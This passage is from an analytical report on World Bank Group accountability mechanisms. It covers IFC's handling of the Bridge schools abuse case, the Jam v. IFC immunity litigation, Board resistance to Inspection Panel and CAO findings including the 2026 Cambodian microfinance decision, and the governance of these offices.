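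Since 2020 the Panel has been able to propose verifying the project-level actions in an action plan. When considering a proposal, the Board looks at the urgency of the remedy, the risk of further harm, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, the complexity of the case, and the risk of retaliation. The Panel has been verifying one such plan, for a coastal project in Togo, but management and the Panel disagree about how far the Panel's mandate goes. The auditors, not the Panel, may check promises to change the Bank's wider systems.

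CAO needs no permission to monitor. It recently replaced its single score for each action with two, one for whether IFC did what it promised and one for whether that worked, as CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026) explains. A single score could hide the difference, because IFC could complete an action that did little about the original failure.

### Who pays, and who can make them

The institutions start from the position that the borrower or client should pay for harm. IFC's standards require a company to avoid harm where it can, reduce what it can't avoid, and compensate for the rest. IFC and MIGA insist that they don't guarantee a project's results or insure against the cost of repairing any harm. They point out that IFC's founding treaty forbids it to manage the companies it invests in. It is reasonable to look to the company first, since it controls the site and makes most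 of the decisions that hurt people.

But a company may refuse to pay or run out of money, and then much depends on the lender's leverage. A lender has the most leverage while it still has money to disburse. With a government, the World Bank can also withhold support for other projects, as it did in Uganda. IFC has less leverage over a company that doesn't expect to need it again. MIGA's leverage is less direct, because its contract is normally with the investor it insures, not the company that runs the project.

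IFC may have little leverage over a company once it has sold its shares or the company has repaid its loan. The Task Force counts these among CAO's most difficult cases because they raise the question of whether IFC should repair harm by itself when a former client will not. IFC adopted principles for leaving investments responsibly in 2024, after it had sold its shares in the owner of the Bridge schools in Kenya.

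### The Bridge schools

Bridge International Academies was Africa's largest chain of low-cost private schools. IFC invested $13.5 million in its parent company in 2013 and 2016. When IFC first invested, Bridge ran 211 schools in Kenya with about 57,000 pupils.

CAO learned of the abuse while investigating a different complaint, which a Kenyan human rights group had filed in 2018 on behalf of parents and teachers. When CAO's staff went to Kenya for that investigation in February 2020, people in Nairobi told them that two Bridge teachers had sexually abused 15 children. Nobody had filed a complaint about this, so CAO's head opened a case without one in September 2020. Four former pupils filed their own complaints between June and August 2023, saying that a teacher had abused and harassed them.

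CAO's report, completed in October 2023, found that IFC had failed to address the risk of child sexual abuse both before investing and while supervising the investment. IFC had known of 23 incidents during the life of the investment, and all but one took place while it was supposed to be supervising.

IFC largely accepted the findings. It said it had made significant improvements after CAO drew its attention to the abuse in February 2020. But Ajay Banga, the World Bank Group's president, told staff in an email on 13 March 2024 that IFC had received reports of abuse early on and had not followed its protocols, and that children had been hurt.

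#### Did IFC interfere?

In 2023 the news site The Intercept alleged that IFC management had interfered with CAO's inquiry. The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer later investigated and found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" CAO, but concluded that IFC could have cooperated in a "more timely, efficient, and rigorous manner", according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, an article by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

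*What does the Bridge Academies case show*, from the campaign group Bank Information Center, reports that IFC and Bridge signed a non-disclosure agreement shortly after CAO found evidence of abuse, and calls this a clear attempt at a cover-up. The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but the agreement alone does not prove the charge, because investors sign such agreements for many reasons, such as protecting commercial information.

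Freshfields's conclusion about intent helps IFC answer the charge of a cover-up, but it helps less with the practical problem that CAO needs IFC's cooperation to investigate and loses time if that cooperation is slow, whatever the motive. The inquiry took three years. In March 2022, about halfway through, IFC sold its shares in the parent company and lost most of its leverage over the schools. It kept a small indirect interest through an investment fund until February 2024.

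#### The plan

CAO recommended that IFC work with Bridge to set up a claims process that would offer survivors and their families counselling, health care, help with legal services and, where appropriate, financial compensation.

The Board approved IFC's action plan in March 2024. IFC promised a programme for survivors of child sexual abuse in the Kenyan counties where Bridge had schools, together with work to prevent abuse. The programme would last three to ten years. IFC also promised to review its other investments for similar risks and to train its staff.

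The plan was the first IFC action plan to include a commitment to fund remedies directly, according to *Kenya* by Inclusive Development International, which campaigned for the survivors. The group also criticised the plan for leaving out compensation. Its director, David Pred, said in Accountability Counsel's *IFC Response to Child Sexual Abuse Investigation Fails Survivors; Evades Responsibility* that the plan "fails to do the one thing that is required of it".

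IFC had planned to finish designing the programme within six months and start it immediately. In July 2025, 16 months after the Board's approval, it presented a preliminary design for a three-year programme costing $12 million. In January 2026 it approved grants to the United Nations Population Fund and UNICEF to run the programme. They were due to start in May but had not started when CAO reported on 28 July 2026.

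An expert committee appointed by IFC disagreed with it about whom the programme was for. Most members thought that Bridge survivors should have priority over the general population, and the committee recommended paying them compensation. IFC refused, arguing that it had to avoid discriminating between survivors, that the programme was a public good, and that it was not responsible for guaranteeing project outcomes. CAO concluded that this reasoning was not fully grounded in good practice. The committee's two chairs resigned in early 2026, reportedly over whether to review the committee's past work and rewrite its terms of reference.

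IFC's argument about discrimination has some merit, since a girl abused in a state school needs a counsellor as much as one abused in a Bridge school. But IFC had failed to supervise Bridge, not the state school. A programme that treats both girls alike may do more good overall while giving Bridge's former pupils nothing in recognition of that failure. The Bank's girls' clubs along the Fort Portal road had the same limitation.

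#### What the four survivors received

In March 2025, ahead of the main programme, IFC began paying a Kenyan organisation to support the four former pupils. Their experience is the best available evidence of how the plan has worked in practice.

At first they had to call a free telephone line, where they reached a different counsellor each time. IFC had this changed after their representatives objected, and they were given a case manager, who was later replaced. When they asked for help earning a living, the organisation told them to write business plans and budgets but gave them little guidance. More than three months after submitting the plans, they had heard nothing.

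A second organisation did better, offering a one-day course on managing money, but it gave only a week's notice and one of the four women could not attend. The other three found the course valuable and each received a grant of 40,000 Kenyan shillings ($309). One has since started a certificate course, and the organisation has promised to pay for further education. The fourth woman had dropped out of her studies to look for work because she was short of money.

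CAO rated this support "partially implemented" and "not effective". IFC fixed some problems when it heard about them, but the support covered only four people, and the main programme is supposed to reach survivors across several counties.

IFC made more progress on its internal reforms. It reviewed about 2,000 active investments, inspected those with the highest risk, and drew up corrective plans where it found gaps, including at other private schools. CAO considered the review comprehensive but could not tell whether the plans were adequate, because IFC did not identify the projects. IFC also refused to create an anonymous channel for reporting abuse in its projects, and the World Bank Group's ethics office does not investigate abuse at a client's school.

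### The 2025 interim approach

IFC and MIGA had been working on a general policy on remedy since 2021, after an external review recommended changes. On 3 April 2025, their boards approved an "interim approach to remedial action" for a three-year trial. They were the first development finance institutions to adopt an explicit policy of this kind.

Under the approach, IFC and MIGA first use their influence to get the client or others responsible to repair the harm. They may then add "enabling activities", such as paying for independent fact-finding, training that helps a community deal with pollution, or a local development project like a job training centre. Management decides case by case, but the Board must approve anything that forms part of an action plan. Every contribution is voluntary and is not an admission of liability.

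The approach does not rule out compensation, but IFC/MIGA expect enabling activities to be the usual form of help. A job training centre might be useful to people who have lost a fishing ground, but it would not pay them for the catch they lost, and people who had lost nothing could use it too.

The boards did not create a remedy fund, which would have set money aside in advance to repair harm. IFC will instead look for money in each project's own financing, in donors' trust funds, or in its administrative budget and the capital it holds against operational risks. MIGA can use only trust funds and its existing budget. Money in a remedy fund would still be available after a client went bankrupt or IFC sold its shares, and managers would not have to take it from a budget they need for something else. But it is hard to decide who should pay into a fund, since a levy on every client would charge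 careful companies for other companies' failures.

#### Management's objections

The first reason IFC and MIGA give for avoiding direct compensation is moral hazard. A company that expects IFC to pay for damage has less reason to prevent or repair it. This is a serious objection to paying while a solvent client is still involved, though IFC could reduce the risk by paying only after the client had done what it could, or by writing a right to recover the money into its contracts. The objection is much weaker when IFC has left the project or the client has collapsed, which is when complainants most need another source of money. The same reasoning applies to IFC itself, because an investor that never pays for bad supervision has less reason to supervise well.

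Management also worries that compensation would encourage lawsuits and erode the principle that lenders and minority shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. It calls such payments "uncharted territory" for development banks. Yet the approach already describes IFC's contributions as voluntary, and IFC could attach the same disclaimer to a cash payment. Some legal risk would remain because a court might not accept the disclaimer, but management has not shown why a payment to a survivor would be so much riskier than a $12 million programme for survivors.

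IFC was willing to budget almost as much for the Kenyan programme as it originally invested in Bridge, so its refusal to compensate four known complainants is hard to explain by cost alone. Management may be more worried about setting a precedent. Bridge was a small investment, and compensating everyone harmed by a large dam or power station could cost far more.

Management adds that open-ended costs could make IFC avoid the poorest and most fragile countries. That would hurt people there who need jobs and electricity. But without compensation, people harmed by a project bear the losses themselves. A capped fund would at least make IFC's share of the cost predictable.

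Carla García Zendejas of the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, answers that "harm is harm", regardless of who caused it (García Zendejas 2025, *World Bank's IFC Finally Adopts Remedial Action Framework*). That is a good reason for someone to help the people affected, but it doesn't settle what share of the cost IFC should pay.

In *Will IFC's Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?*, the campaign group Bank Information Center calls the approach potentially a positive step but says it has yet to see how IFC and MIGA will change their practice. The trial runs until mid-2028, and the boards will then consider a final policy.

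### The power plant at Mundra

Management's worry about lawsuits follows a 2015 case in which people living near the Tata Mundra coal-fired power station, in the Indian state of Gujarat, sued IFC in Washington. IFC had lent $450 million to the plant's owner, Coastal Gujarat Power, on condition that the company met environmental standards. The plaintiffs included fishermen, farmers, a village government and a fishworkers' organisation. They said that the plant had damaged their environment, health and livelihoods, and that IFC had negligently failed to enforce its own conditions.

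According to the case summary in Midpage's *Budha Jam v. International Finance*, CAO had already criticised IFC's supervision and found that IFC had not complied with its own policies. The finding brought the plaintiffs no remedy, because IFC neither made the company repair the damage nor withdrew its support.

#### The question of immunity

The first obstacle was a 1945 law that gives international organisations in the United States "the same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Lower courts had read this as the nearly absolute immunity that governments had in 1945. In 1976, however, Congress passed a law that lets people sue foreign governments in some circumstances, including over certain commercial activities. The plaintiffs argued that international organisations should now have only this narrower immunity.

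The plaintiffs in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* lost in the district court in 2016 and on appeal in 2017. On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to one (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). It held that international organisations have the same immunity that foreign governments have today. Perkins and Pei describe the ruling as a reversal of decades of precedent (*Jam v. International Finance Corp*, 2019).

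The ruling did not decide whether IFC had done anything wrong or whether the lawsuit could proceed. The case went back to the district court, where the plaintiffs had to show that it fell within one of the exceptions in the 1976 law.

#### Why the suit failed

The plaintiffs relied on the exception for lawsuits "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, or upon an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere. They argued that their lawsuit qualified because IFC had made its decisions about the loan at its Washington headquarters. The district court disagreed and dismissed the case in February 2020, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal on 6 July 2021.

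In the D.C. Circuit's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), Judge Judith Rogers wrote that a court must look for the core of a lawsuit, however the plaintiffs describe it. She relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about a traveller who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. The traveller could not sue the Austrian railway in an American court, because the sale of the pass was not wrongful and the events that caused the injury happened in Austria.

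Rogers applied the same reasoning to Mundra. Without the plant's operation and the injuries in India, IFC would have done nothing wrong by paying out the loan. It made no difference if, as the plaintiffs alleged, nobody would have built the plant without IFC's money. The judges found no legal basis for the plaintiffs' argument that the court should consider only IFC's conduct and ignore the power company's. The court also held that IFC had not waived its immunity, a point it had already decided in 2017.

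When people harmed by a project complain to CAO or the Panel, these bodies can judge only the lender, so they treat its decisions in Washington as central. The American court treated the same decisions as secondary to what the company did in India. The plaintiffs could have tried to sue the company there, but that would not have tested IFC's responsibility for its own supervision.

The 2019 ruling still matters for disputes that centre on commercial conduct in the United States, and the appeals court said it was deciding only this particular complaint. But most people who complain about development projects live near the project and suffer the harm there, so they would run into the same difficulty and probably still lose, though for a different reason than before the Supreme Court ruling.

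### Do complaint mechanisms justify immunity?

The Mundra litigation offers little evidence for the Task Force's claim that complaint mechanisms support the World Bank Group's immunities, when that claim is applied to American law. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning for dismissing the suit depended on where the harmful conduct took place, and the court did not cite the existence of CAO, IFC's complaints office, as a reason.

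The claim makes more sense as a political argument. Governments grant these immunities and can narrow them, and they may be less inclined to do so if injured people have another way to seek redress. A court in another country could also consider such alternatives if its law allowed this. As an alternative, CAO offers villagers an independent investigation, which they might not get from a court that dismisses their case at the start, but it cannot offer an enforceable judgment or damages.

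Immunity is usually justified as a way to protect a shared institution from any one country's courts. That reason holds whether or not the institution has a complaint mechanism, but it doesn't justify leaving people without compensation. An institution could keep its immunity and still agree to pay when its own investigators find that it contributed to harm.

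## How management and boards resist investigations and findings

Management and boards have reasons to avoid findings of fault, which are embarrassing and usually lead to action plans that cost money. If the institution had to pay whenever its own investigators found fault, it would have a strong additional reason to prevent such findings. Management and boards have offered action plans early, voted investigations down, interpreted the complaints offices' mandates narrowly, held back reports and disputed the facts. Most of this happened within the rules, and some of the objections had merit, because complaints offices also make mistakes. But the people who rule on an objection often have a stake in the outcome.

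### Plans in place of investigations

During the Panel's first five years, the usual way to avoid an investigation was to promise to fix the project. After a complaint arrived, management or the borrower would draw up an action plan and present it to the directors before they decided on the Panel's recommendation. The directors then had to choose between help that seemed immediately available and an inquiry into past mistakes.

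In Rondônia, Brazil, rubber tappers and small farmers complained in 1995 about a Bank project that was supposed to protect the forest they depended on. The Panel recommended an investigation, but in January 1996 the Board decided against one and instead asked the Panel to review the progress of management's plan. A year later, people who had lost their land to Brazil's Itaparica dam complained that the irrigated farms they had expected in return were still unfinished, about nine years after the reservoir filled. Brazil's government produced its own plan before the Board met. Directors from borrowing countries opposed an investigation, and a narrow majority of the Board rejected it.

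The same year, the Board compromised with India after people living near the coal-fired power stations at Singrauli complained about resettlement. Management admitted some failures and agreed a plan with the power company. The Board authorised an investigation but restricted the Panel to working from its offices in Washington. By early 1999 the Board had authorised only one full investigation, into the planned Arun dam in Nepal.

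An early plan can help complainants, who may get money or land months before an investigation would have ended. But in these cases nobody independent had yet established what had gone wrong, so the directors could not tell whether the plan dealt with it. Borrowing governments also had a reason to support one another. An investigation of the Bank's staff would reveal much about how a government had treated its own citizens, and a director who helped Brazil in 1997 might need Brazil's help later.

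In April 1999 the Board issued a clarification of the 1993 resolution that was meant to end the practice. When the Panel recommended an investigation, the Board could now question only whether the complaint was eligible. Management had to send its response to the Panel, including any steps it planned to take, and could not approach the Board about the case until the Panel had finished. In return, borrowing countries got a test that compares the harm with what would have happened without the project, and a ban on the Panel appearing to investigate the borrower.

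An early plan can still prevent an investigation, but the Panel now judges whether the plan is good enough. This is a real improvement, because that decision used to be left to directors who were under pressure from the government concerned. The eligibility tests became the Board's main remaining ground for refusing an investigation, and it used them to reject the Rogun complaint in 2025.

### The Qinghai project

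Two months after the clarification, the Board considered a $160 million anti-poverty project in western China. One part would have moved about 58,000 poor farmers to newly irrigated land elsewhere in Qinghai province, in an area where Tibetan and Mongolian herders lived. The International Campaign for Tibet, based in Washington, complained to the Panel on behalf of people in the area. The Board approved the project but told management to spend nothing on the Qinghai part until the Panel had reported.

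In April 2000 the Panel reported that staff had broken the Bank's rules on environmental assessment, resettlement and indigenous peoples. Some staff had argued that the rules allowed them to adapt to conditions in China. The Panel did not accept that the same policy could require much less in one country than in another.

Management proposed to do further studies and then go ahead. Several directors wanted the revised project to come back to the Board for another vote. China rejected this condition. In July 2000 it withdrew its request for the money and said it would resettle the farmers with its own funds.

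The directors had backed management over the Narmada dam, but this time many of them refused. The result was still similar to India's in 1993. The Bank avoided funding a project that broke its rules, but the herders lost whatever protection those rules might have given them. A borrower with its own money can leave when the Bank's conditions become too strict, which gives directors a reason to hesitate before insisting on them.

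### Reports that wait for the Board

Management and the Board can also delay the publication of findings after the investigators have finished. CAO publishes its investigation report only once the Board has approved IFC's response, so the public can't read the report until management has written that response and the directors have agreed on it, however long that takes.

In 2025 ICIJ reported that for more than a year IFC's Board had suppressed a damning CAO report on abuses at a rubber company IFC had financed in Liberia. "Suppressed" implies that the directors meant to hide the report, but waiting for a satisfactory plan would have caused the same delay. A fixed publication deadline would make it easier to tell which had happened, and would let complainants use the findings while IFC was still deciding how to respond.

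Delay can also reduce IFC's leverage over its clients, as it did in the case that has most tested CAO's authority. Between February 2022, when the complaint was filed, and July 2024, two Cambodian lenders repaid five of the IFC loans that CAO was examining.

### The Cambodian borrowers

Microfinance means small loans and other banking services for people ordinary banks tend to turn away. Cambodia's microfinance lenders began as charities, and the original model was to lend to groups without collateral. Many have since become commercial banks, and most loans now go to individuals who hand over a land title as security. According to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), the average loan grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, rising from 67 to 188 per cent of the country's income per person. Human Rights Watch (2026)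 puts IFC's investment in these lenders at more than $400 million over ten years.

The loans have helped many people. The share of Cambodian households that borrowed from formal lenders quadrupled between 2004 and 2016, and a World Bank study found that the growth in microcredit had improved household finances and welfare. Many of these borrowers had depended on moneylenders, who charged more and wanted their money back sooner.

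In February 2022 two Cambodian human rights groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to CAO on behalf of 19 borrowers from six lenders. IFC had made 13 investments in these lenders, directly or through investment funds. The borrowers said that loan officers had lent them more than they could repay and then harassed them at home, threatened to take them to the local authorities, and pressed them to sell land or take their children out of school. They asked CAO to keep their names secret.

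Some of the parties were interested in mediation, but they could not all agree to it. On 13 June 2023 CAO decided to investigate.

### IFC's attempt to stop the investigation

Management can ask the Board to review a CAO decision to investigate, and IFC did so on 29 June 2023. It argued that its environmental and social policy did not cover how a lender treats borrowers, and that the complaint was therefore outside CAO's mandate. LICADHO's *Cambodia* (2023) called the request unprecedented.

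The directors had ten working days to decide on IFC's request, and extended the period to 28 July. One of their committees discussed the request on 21 July. IFC withdrew it on 28 July, according to the case record in CAO's *Cambodia*, and the investigation began on 1 August. The directors had therefore heard IFC's argument about the policy but had not ruled on it, and CAO then spent two years applying the opposite interpretation.

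### What CAO found

CAO's team spent three weeks in Cambodia in 2024 and met all 18 households. It also interviewed 30 other borrowers, picking five at random from each lender's lists, so it would not rely only on people who had complained.

Fifteen of the 18 complainants said they had lost income after selling farmland or other assets to repay their debts. Ten had taken children aged 13 to 17 out of school, and all the children had started work. Six had cut down on food. All but one said that loan officers had threatened them. These are the complainants' own accounts, but several independent studies of Cambodian borrowers had found similar problems. The 18 cases cannot show how common such treatment is, and CAO did not present them as an evaluation of Cambodian microfinance as a whole.

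CAO concluded that IFC had broken its own policy both before investing and while supervising the investments. IFC had rated all 13 as medium or low risk and had not required lenders to identify vulnerable borrowers or take special precautions for them. It had confirmed that the lenders had complaint procedures, but had not checked whether borrowers could use them safely.

The World Bank Group already had warnings of the danger. In 2009 a World Bank-funded assessment described Cambodians' inability to repay loans as a grave concern, and in 2015 an IFC paper warned about over-indebtedness there. IFC had also helped set up a credit bureau so that lenders could check what people already owed. CAO criticized IFC for not applying this knowledge consistently to its own investments.

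### Whether the policy covers borrowers

IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) called the harm serious but denied that IFC had broken the policy. IFC's best textual argument is a footnote that defines social impacts as effects of the business activity it supports on the "surrounding community and workers" and does not mention customers.

IFC also says that when a farmer borrows to grow cassava, the business activity it supports is the cassava growing, not the lending. On this reading, the policy could protect a neighbour whose water the farmer polluted, but not the farmer who had to sell the field to repay the loan. IFC says it deals with harm from the loan itself separately, through client protection principles that it writes into some of its contracts.

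CAO answered that the policy applies to all of IFC's investments and to every social effect it does not specifically exclude, and that the policy does not exclude borrowers. The policy also commits IFC to ensuring that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people, and many microfinance borrowers are poor. IFC's list of things it will not finance includes, under the heading of microfinance, activities that impinge on indigenous peoples' land without their documented consent.

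IFC replied that this entry concerns what a small business does on indigenous land, not whether an indigenous person can use land as security. It warned that CAO's interpretation could lead lenders to turn indigenous people away. This concern about consequences is reasonable, but it does not determine what the entry means.

The footnote's more specific wording supports IFC's reading, but CAO's fits the policy's stated purpose better, since losing farmland is the sort of harm the policy exists to prevent. Other banks' rules don't resolve the question. IFC points out that the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development recently clarified that their environmental and social rules cover consumers only on product safety, but it acknowledges that the European Investment Bank has taken a broader approach since 2022. If two banks needed to clarify their rules,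 the older wording may well have been open to both readings.

### Disagreements about the facts

IFC's argument for a separate system is stronger if that system worked. CAO found that IFC reviewed lenders' written policies before investing, rarely interviewed borrowers, and did not monitor afterwards whether the lenders followed the client protection principles. IFC said it checked samples of loan files and visited lenders every year to interview managers and staff. But a lender's managers may not know, or may not say, how a loan officer behaves in a village. IFC accepted that the investigation had confirmed the need for stronger monitoring and said it was introducing formal procedures.

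IFC and CAO also disagreed about causes. All 18 complainants had borrowed from lenders with no connection to IFC as well as from those it financed, some of them since 2007. Droughts, floods and the pandemic had also made it harder for people to repay. IFC is right that nobody can trace a family's debts to a single loan, but CAO only had to establish that IFC's failures were related to the harm. A lender that doesn't check what a family already owes can make an existing problem worse.

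The complainants told IFC that none of the lenders it financed had seized their land or enforced a sale. CAO reported that people had sold land because debt collectors pressured them, or because they feared the lender would auction it for less than it was worth. Both accounts can be true, and a record of court cases and seizures would leave out most of what CAO described.

A similar disagreement arose over seven indigenous complainants, who had sold plots that overlapped with communal land. Five had sold to members of their own community, so IFC argued that the community had not suffered. CAO also counted the livelihoods the sellers had lost.

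IFC had a fair objection to the procedure. It did not learn until June 2025 that the complainants were 18 individuals from different parts of the country, and the lenders never received the details they needed to check the loan files. The complainants had asked for confidentiality because they were afraid, but confidentiality made IFC's defence harder and may have delayed practical help. In November 2022, IFC offered to help the lenders review the complainants' cases, but the complainants' representatives did not take up the offer.

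### What the Board decided

CAO submitted its report on 14 October 2025. IFC met the complainants for the first time the following month, and they welcomed its proposal to help them take their cases to the lenders. In February 2026, IFC told the Board that it would not present a management action plan because it had not broken the policy. Five weeks later, however, it presented such a plan in response to another CAO investigation, in its *Management Report and Management Action Plan* (2026) on the Vietnamese bank ABBank.

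The Board approved IFC's response on 23 June 2026. In the statement that IFC published the next day, the directors "recognized that there has been no policy noncompliance". They did not explain how they had interpreted the disputed passages. CAO's report came out only then, more than eight months after CAO had submitted it.

The directors nevertheless approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants. IFC will hire a local facilitator to help them seek easier loan terms, such as lower interest or later repayment, and use Cambodia's complaint and mediation services. It will also support a new financial ombudsman and better training for about 65,000 loan officers. Much of this was already in IFC's February report. But IFC had expected the Group's evaluation department to monitor its work, and the Board instead assigned CAO to monitor the help for the 18.

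In November 2025, 11 of the 18 said they still owed money to lenders that IFC financed. Easier loan terms from those lenders would come too late for the other seven and would not restore land that any of the 18 had already sold. CAO had recommended considering debt forgiveness and help with earning a living, as well as restructuring. Human Rights Watch criticised the plan for including no compensation, debt relief or return of land, and for relying on complaint procedures that it and CAO had found ineffective.

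### The other microfinance cases

The directors also told CAO to suspend its other cases about the treatment of microfinance borrowers and to take no new ones while they discussed the policy. CAO (2026) published the decision on 6 July and listed nine cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. ICIJ counted ten in Cambodia, perhaps because it included the case that CAO had already investigated. CAO was to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help as the first 18 instead of an investigation.

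In its February report, IFC said the nine Cambodian cases were in mediation and were seen as undermining the lenders' own complaint procedures. It also questioned whether CAO should have accepted them, since CAO's rules bar complaints that repeat an earlier one. But the borrowers were different people, and a settlement with one family would not pay the debts of the others.

Suspending the cases is harder to justify than rejecting a finding, because mediation does not require anyone to decide whether IFC broke its policy. The directors had left open whether the policy should cover borrowers in future, and they could have let the talks finish in the meantime. A possible legal argument for suspension is that CAO can mediate only on matters within its remit, so the mediations would lose their basis if the policy did not cover borrowers. Arna Hartmann, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University and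 has worked with development banks on accountability, told ICIJ that the decision was "unheard of" and would hurt people with open complaints.

### The resignation of CAO's head

Janine Ferretti, who led CAO, resigned the day after the Board's statement, effective 1 August. Ferretti (2026) wrote in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* that she had decided to leave "in the wake of the Board's decision, and after careful reflection". Her statement leaves little doubt that the decision was the reason, though she did not accuse the directors of acting improperly.

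In a reply that IFC (2026) published the same day, the Board accepted her resignation, praised her work and reaffirmed the importance of a strong, independent mechanism. The Board was already recruiting a head for the office that will replace CAO under the 2026 merger, so CAO lost its leader during the transition.

ICIJ also reported that an earlier draft of CAO's report had described the lenders' practices in far more detail than the version that went to the Board. The difference alone doesn't prove that anyone pressured CAO to soften the report. CAO had sent the draft to IFC and the complainants in June 2025 to check the facts, and had to protect people's identities, so it may have removed details for ordinary reasons.

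### Who decides what the rule means

The directors have a reasonable case. They approve the policy and answer to the governments that own IFC. If CAO could settle every ambiguity in the policy, it could create obligations that member governments had never accepted and that staff had no reason to expect when they made an investment. CAO's own rules forbid it from judging whether the policy is adequate. The Board also arranged help for people who, by its interpretation, were not entitled to any under the policy.

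Critics reply that the institution under investigation changed the meaning of the rule after it lost. Bank Information Center (2026) called the decision a "coup" against the accountability system and warned that the directors could now ignore any inconvenient finding. More than 100 organisations and experts objected, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026).

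The charge is not quite right about management, which had taken the same position since November 2022, before CAO had found anything. It is more convincing about the Board. The directors could have ruled on the policy's scope in July 2023, when the question was already before them. The complainants might still have lost, but the directors would have chosen an interpretation without knowing what CAO would find or how much accepting its findings might cost IFC. By 2026 they knew who would benefit from each interpretation and roughly what CAO wanted IFC to do.

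The Board made this worse by announcing its conclusion without an explanation, although CAO had set out its interpretation paragraph by paragraph and management had answered in similar detail. If the Board had published its reasons, outsiders could judge whether it had interpreted the policy or merely sided with management, and CAO would know how to read similar wording in the next case. The directors could also have accepted CAO's interpretation for this case and narrowed the policy for later investments, though IFC would then have had to present an ordinary action plan.

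### Pressure to reverse the decision

Campaigners have tried to get the decision reversed. Inclusive Development International's *Joint letter to IAMnet* asked the network of complaint mechanisms to respond to the decision, and researchers and other organisations have also protested. On 9 August 2026, indigenous communities and their supporters called on the World Bank Group to provide a remedy (CENTRAL, *Indigenous Communities, CSOs Tell World Bank*, 2026).

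In October the outcome still depended partly on a review of IFC's environmental and social rules. The Board has promised to consider in that review whether the rules should protect borrowers. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) points out that the review will determine which responsibilities the merged complaints office can examine. If the new rules clearly exclude borrowers, the office will have to reject complaints like the one from Cambodia, however independent its investigators are. If the rules include borrowers, IFC will find it much harder to argue that such complaints are outside the mandate.

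## Who controls the mechanism

CAO, the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service all report to the Board. This keeps them out of the president's chain of command but gives them little protection from the Board's own directors. When the Board overruled CAO on the Cambodian loans, CAO therefore had no higher body to appeal to.

In practice, an "independent" accountability mechanism is independent of management. How independent it is depends on who chooses its head, how long that person can serve, what jobs they can take afterwards, who sets the budget and who writes the rules.

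### Appointments, terms and money

The president nominates the Panel's three members and the Board appoints them. At CAO, a selection panel that includes directors and Board-approved representatives of civil society and business first considers candidates. The president then nominates the head and the Board confirms the choice. The president, who is management's most senior official, therefore helps choose the people who will investigate management, though at CAO outsiders do too.

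The table compares the main arrangements, using the World Bank Group Task Force's March 2026 draft report and, for the merged office, CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026).

| Office | Leadership | Term | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel | Three members who take turns as chair | 5 years, not renewable | Board |
| CAO | One director general | 5 years | Board |
| Asian Development Bank, investigations | A permanent chair and two part-time members | 5 years for the chair, not renewable | Board |
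| Asian Development Bank, mediation | One special project facilitator | 3 years, extendable by 2 | President |
| Merged World Bank Group office | One director general | 5 years, not renewable | Board |

The head of a complaint office who hopes for a second term has a reason not to upset whoever decides on it. A single term removes that incentive, but the office then loses good heads as well as bad ones. The African Development Bank gives its director one six-year term, while the heads at the Inter-American bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development can each be reappointed once. The Task Force thought a panel with outside members could decide on renewals to reduce the conflict of interest.

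Bans on later employment are meant to reduce the temptation to go easy on the World Bank Group in the hope of a job there. Former Panel members are banned for life from working for the Group, and the same ban will apply to the head of the merged office. At CAO, conflict-of-interest rules cover the staff as well as the head, which matters because staff do much of the interviewing and drafting, and some may want a career elsewhere in the Group. But strict separation can also exclude people with useful experience. The Task Force believed that the Panel had worked better when a former senior Bank official managed it, because that person knew how development projects operate.

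Directors can also control an office less visibly, through its budget. If they dislike its investigations, they can give it less money without changing its rules, and the office has to ask them for funding every year. It would be weaker still if it had to ask the president.

### The Asian bank's mediator

The Asian Development Bank divides control of its complaint mechanism between its Board and its president. The compliance panel reports to the Board, while the special project facilitator, who runs mediation, reports to the president. The two also have separate funding processes, and the Board leads only the compliance panel's.

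One argument for this arrangement is that the bank's staff may be quicker to help a facilitator who has the president's backing. The facilitator does not judge the staff but needs their help to reach a settlement. However, the president is also responsible for the project that people are complaining about and may prefer a quick, quiet settlement to a good one. If the president has a say in the facilitator's two-year extension, the facilitator has a personal reason to go along with that preference.

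The Task Force warned that copying the arrangement would make mediation at the World Bank Group less independent. It also noted that the Asian bank's two heads seem to work together without conflict, perhaps because they do not compete for the same budget. The Asian bank is reviewing its policy, and one option is for the facilitator to report to the Board.

### The short life of the Secretary

The World Bank has changed how its complaint system is controlled three times since 2020. The first change followed a two-year standoff over how to strengthen the Panel. Campaigners and former Panel members wanted a power to monitor action plans, a mediation service independent of management, and up to two years to complain after a project or loan ended, according to Devex's *Fears grow World Bank board could compromise on accountability reforms*. In 2020 the directors agreed to let the Panel verify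 some plans with the Board's agreement, created the Dispute Resolution Service, and set the time limit for complaints at 15 months. David Hunter, the lawyer who had welcomed the original Panel, told Devex that the outcome was "better than it could have been".

The directors also put the Panel, which had been a separate organisation, and the new mediation service inside a larger body, the World Bank Accountability Mechanism, led by the Accountability Mechanism Secretary. Decisions about shared staff and money can make an investigation easier or harder, even if the Secretary never touches a finding. In Accountability Counsel's *Joint Civil Society Statement* (2020), 18 campaign groups asked the Bank to fill the post with someone who had experience of mediation and a record of commitment to the independence of both the Panel and the wider mechanism.

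The arrangement lasted from 2021 to 2024 and caused friction between the two sides. In January 2025 the directors abolished the post and left the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service as parallel units, each reporting directly to the Board. The Task Force reports much less friction since then. Seventeen months after abolishing the post, the directors decided to put both units under a single head again, this time together with CAO.

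### Three options and no crisis

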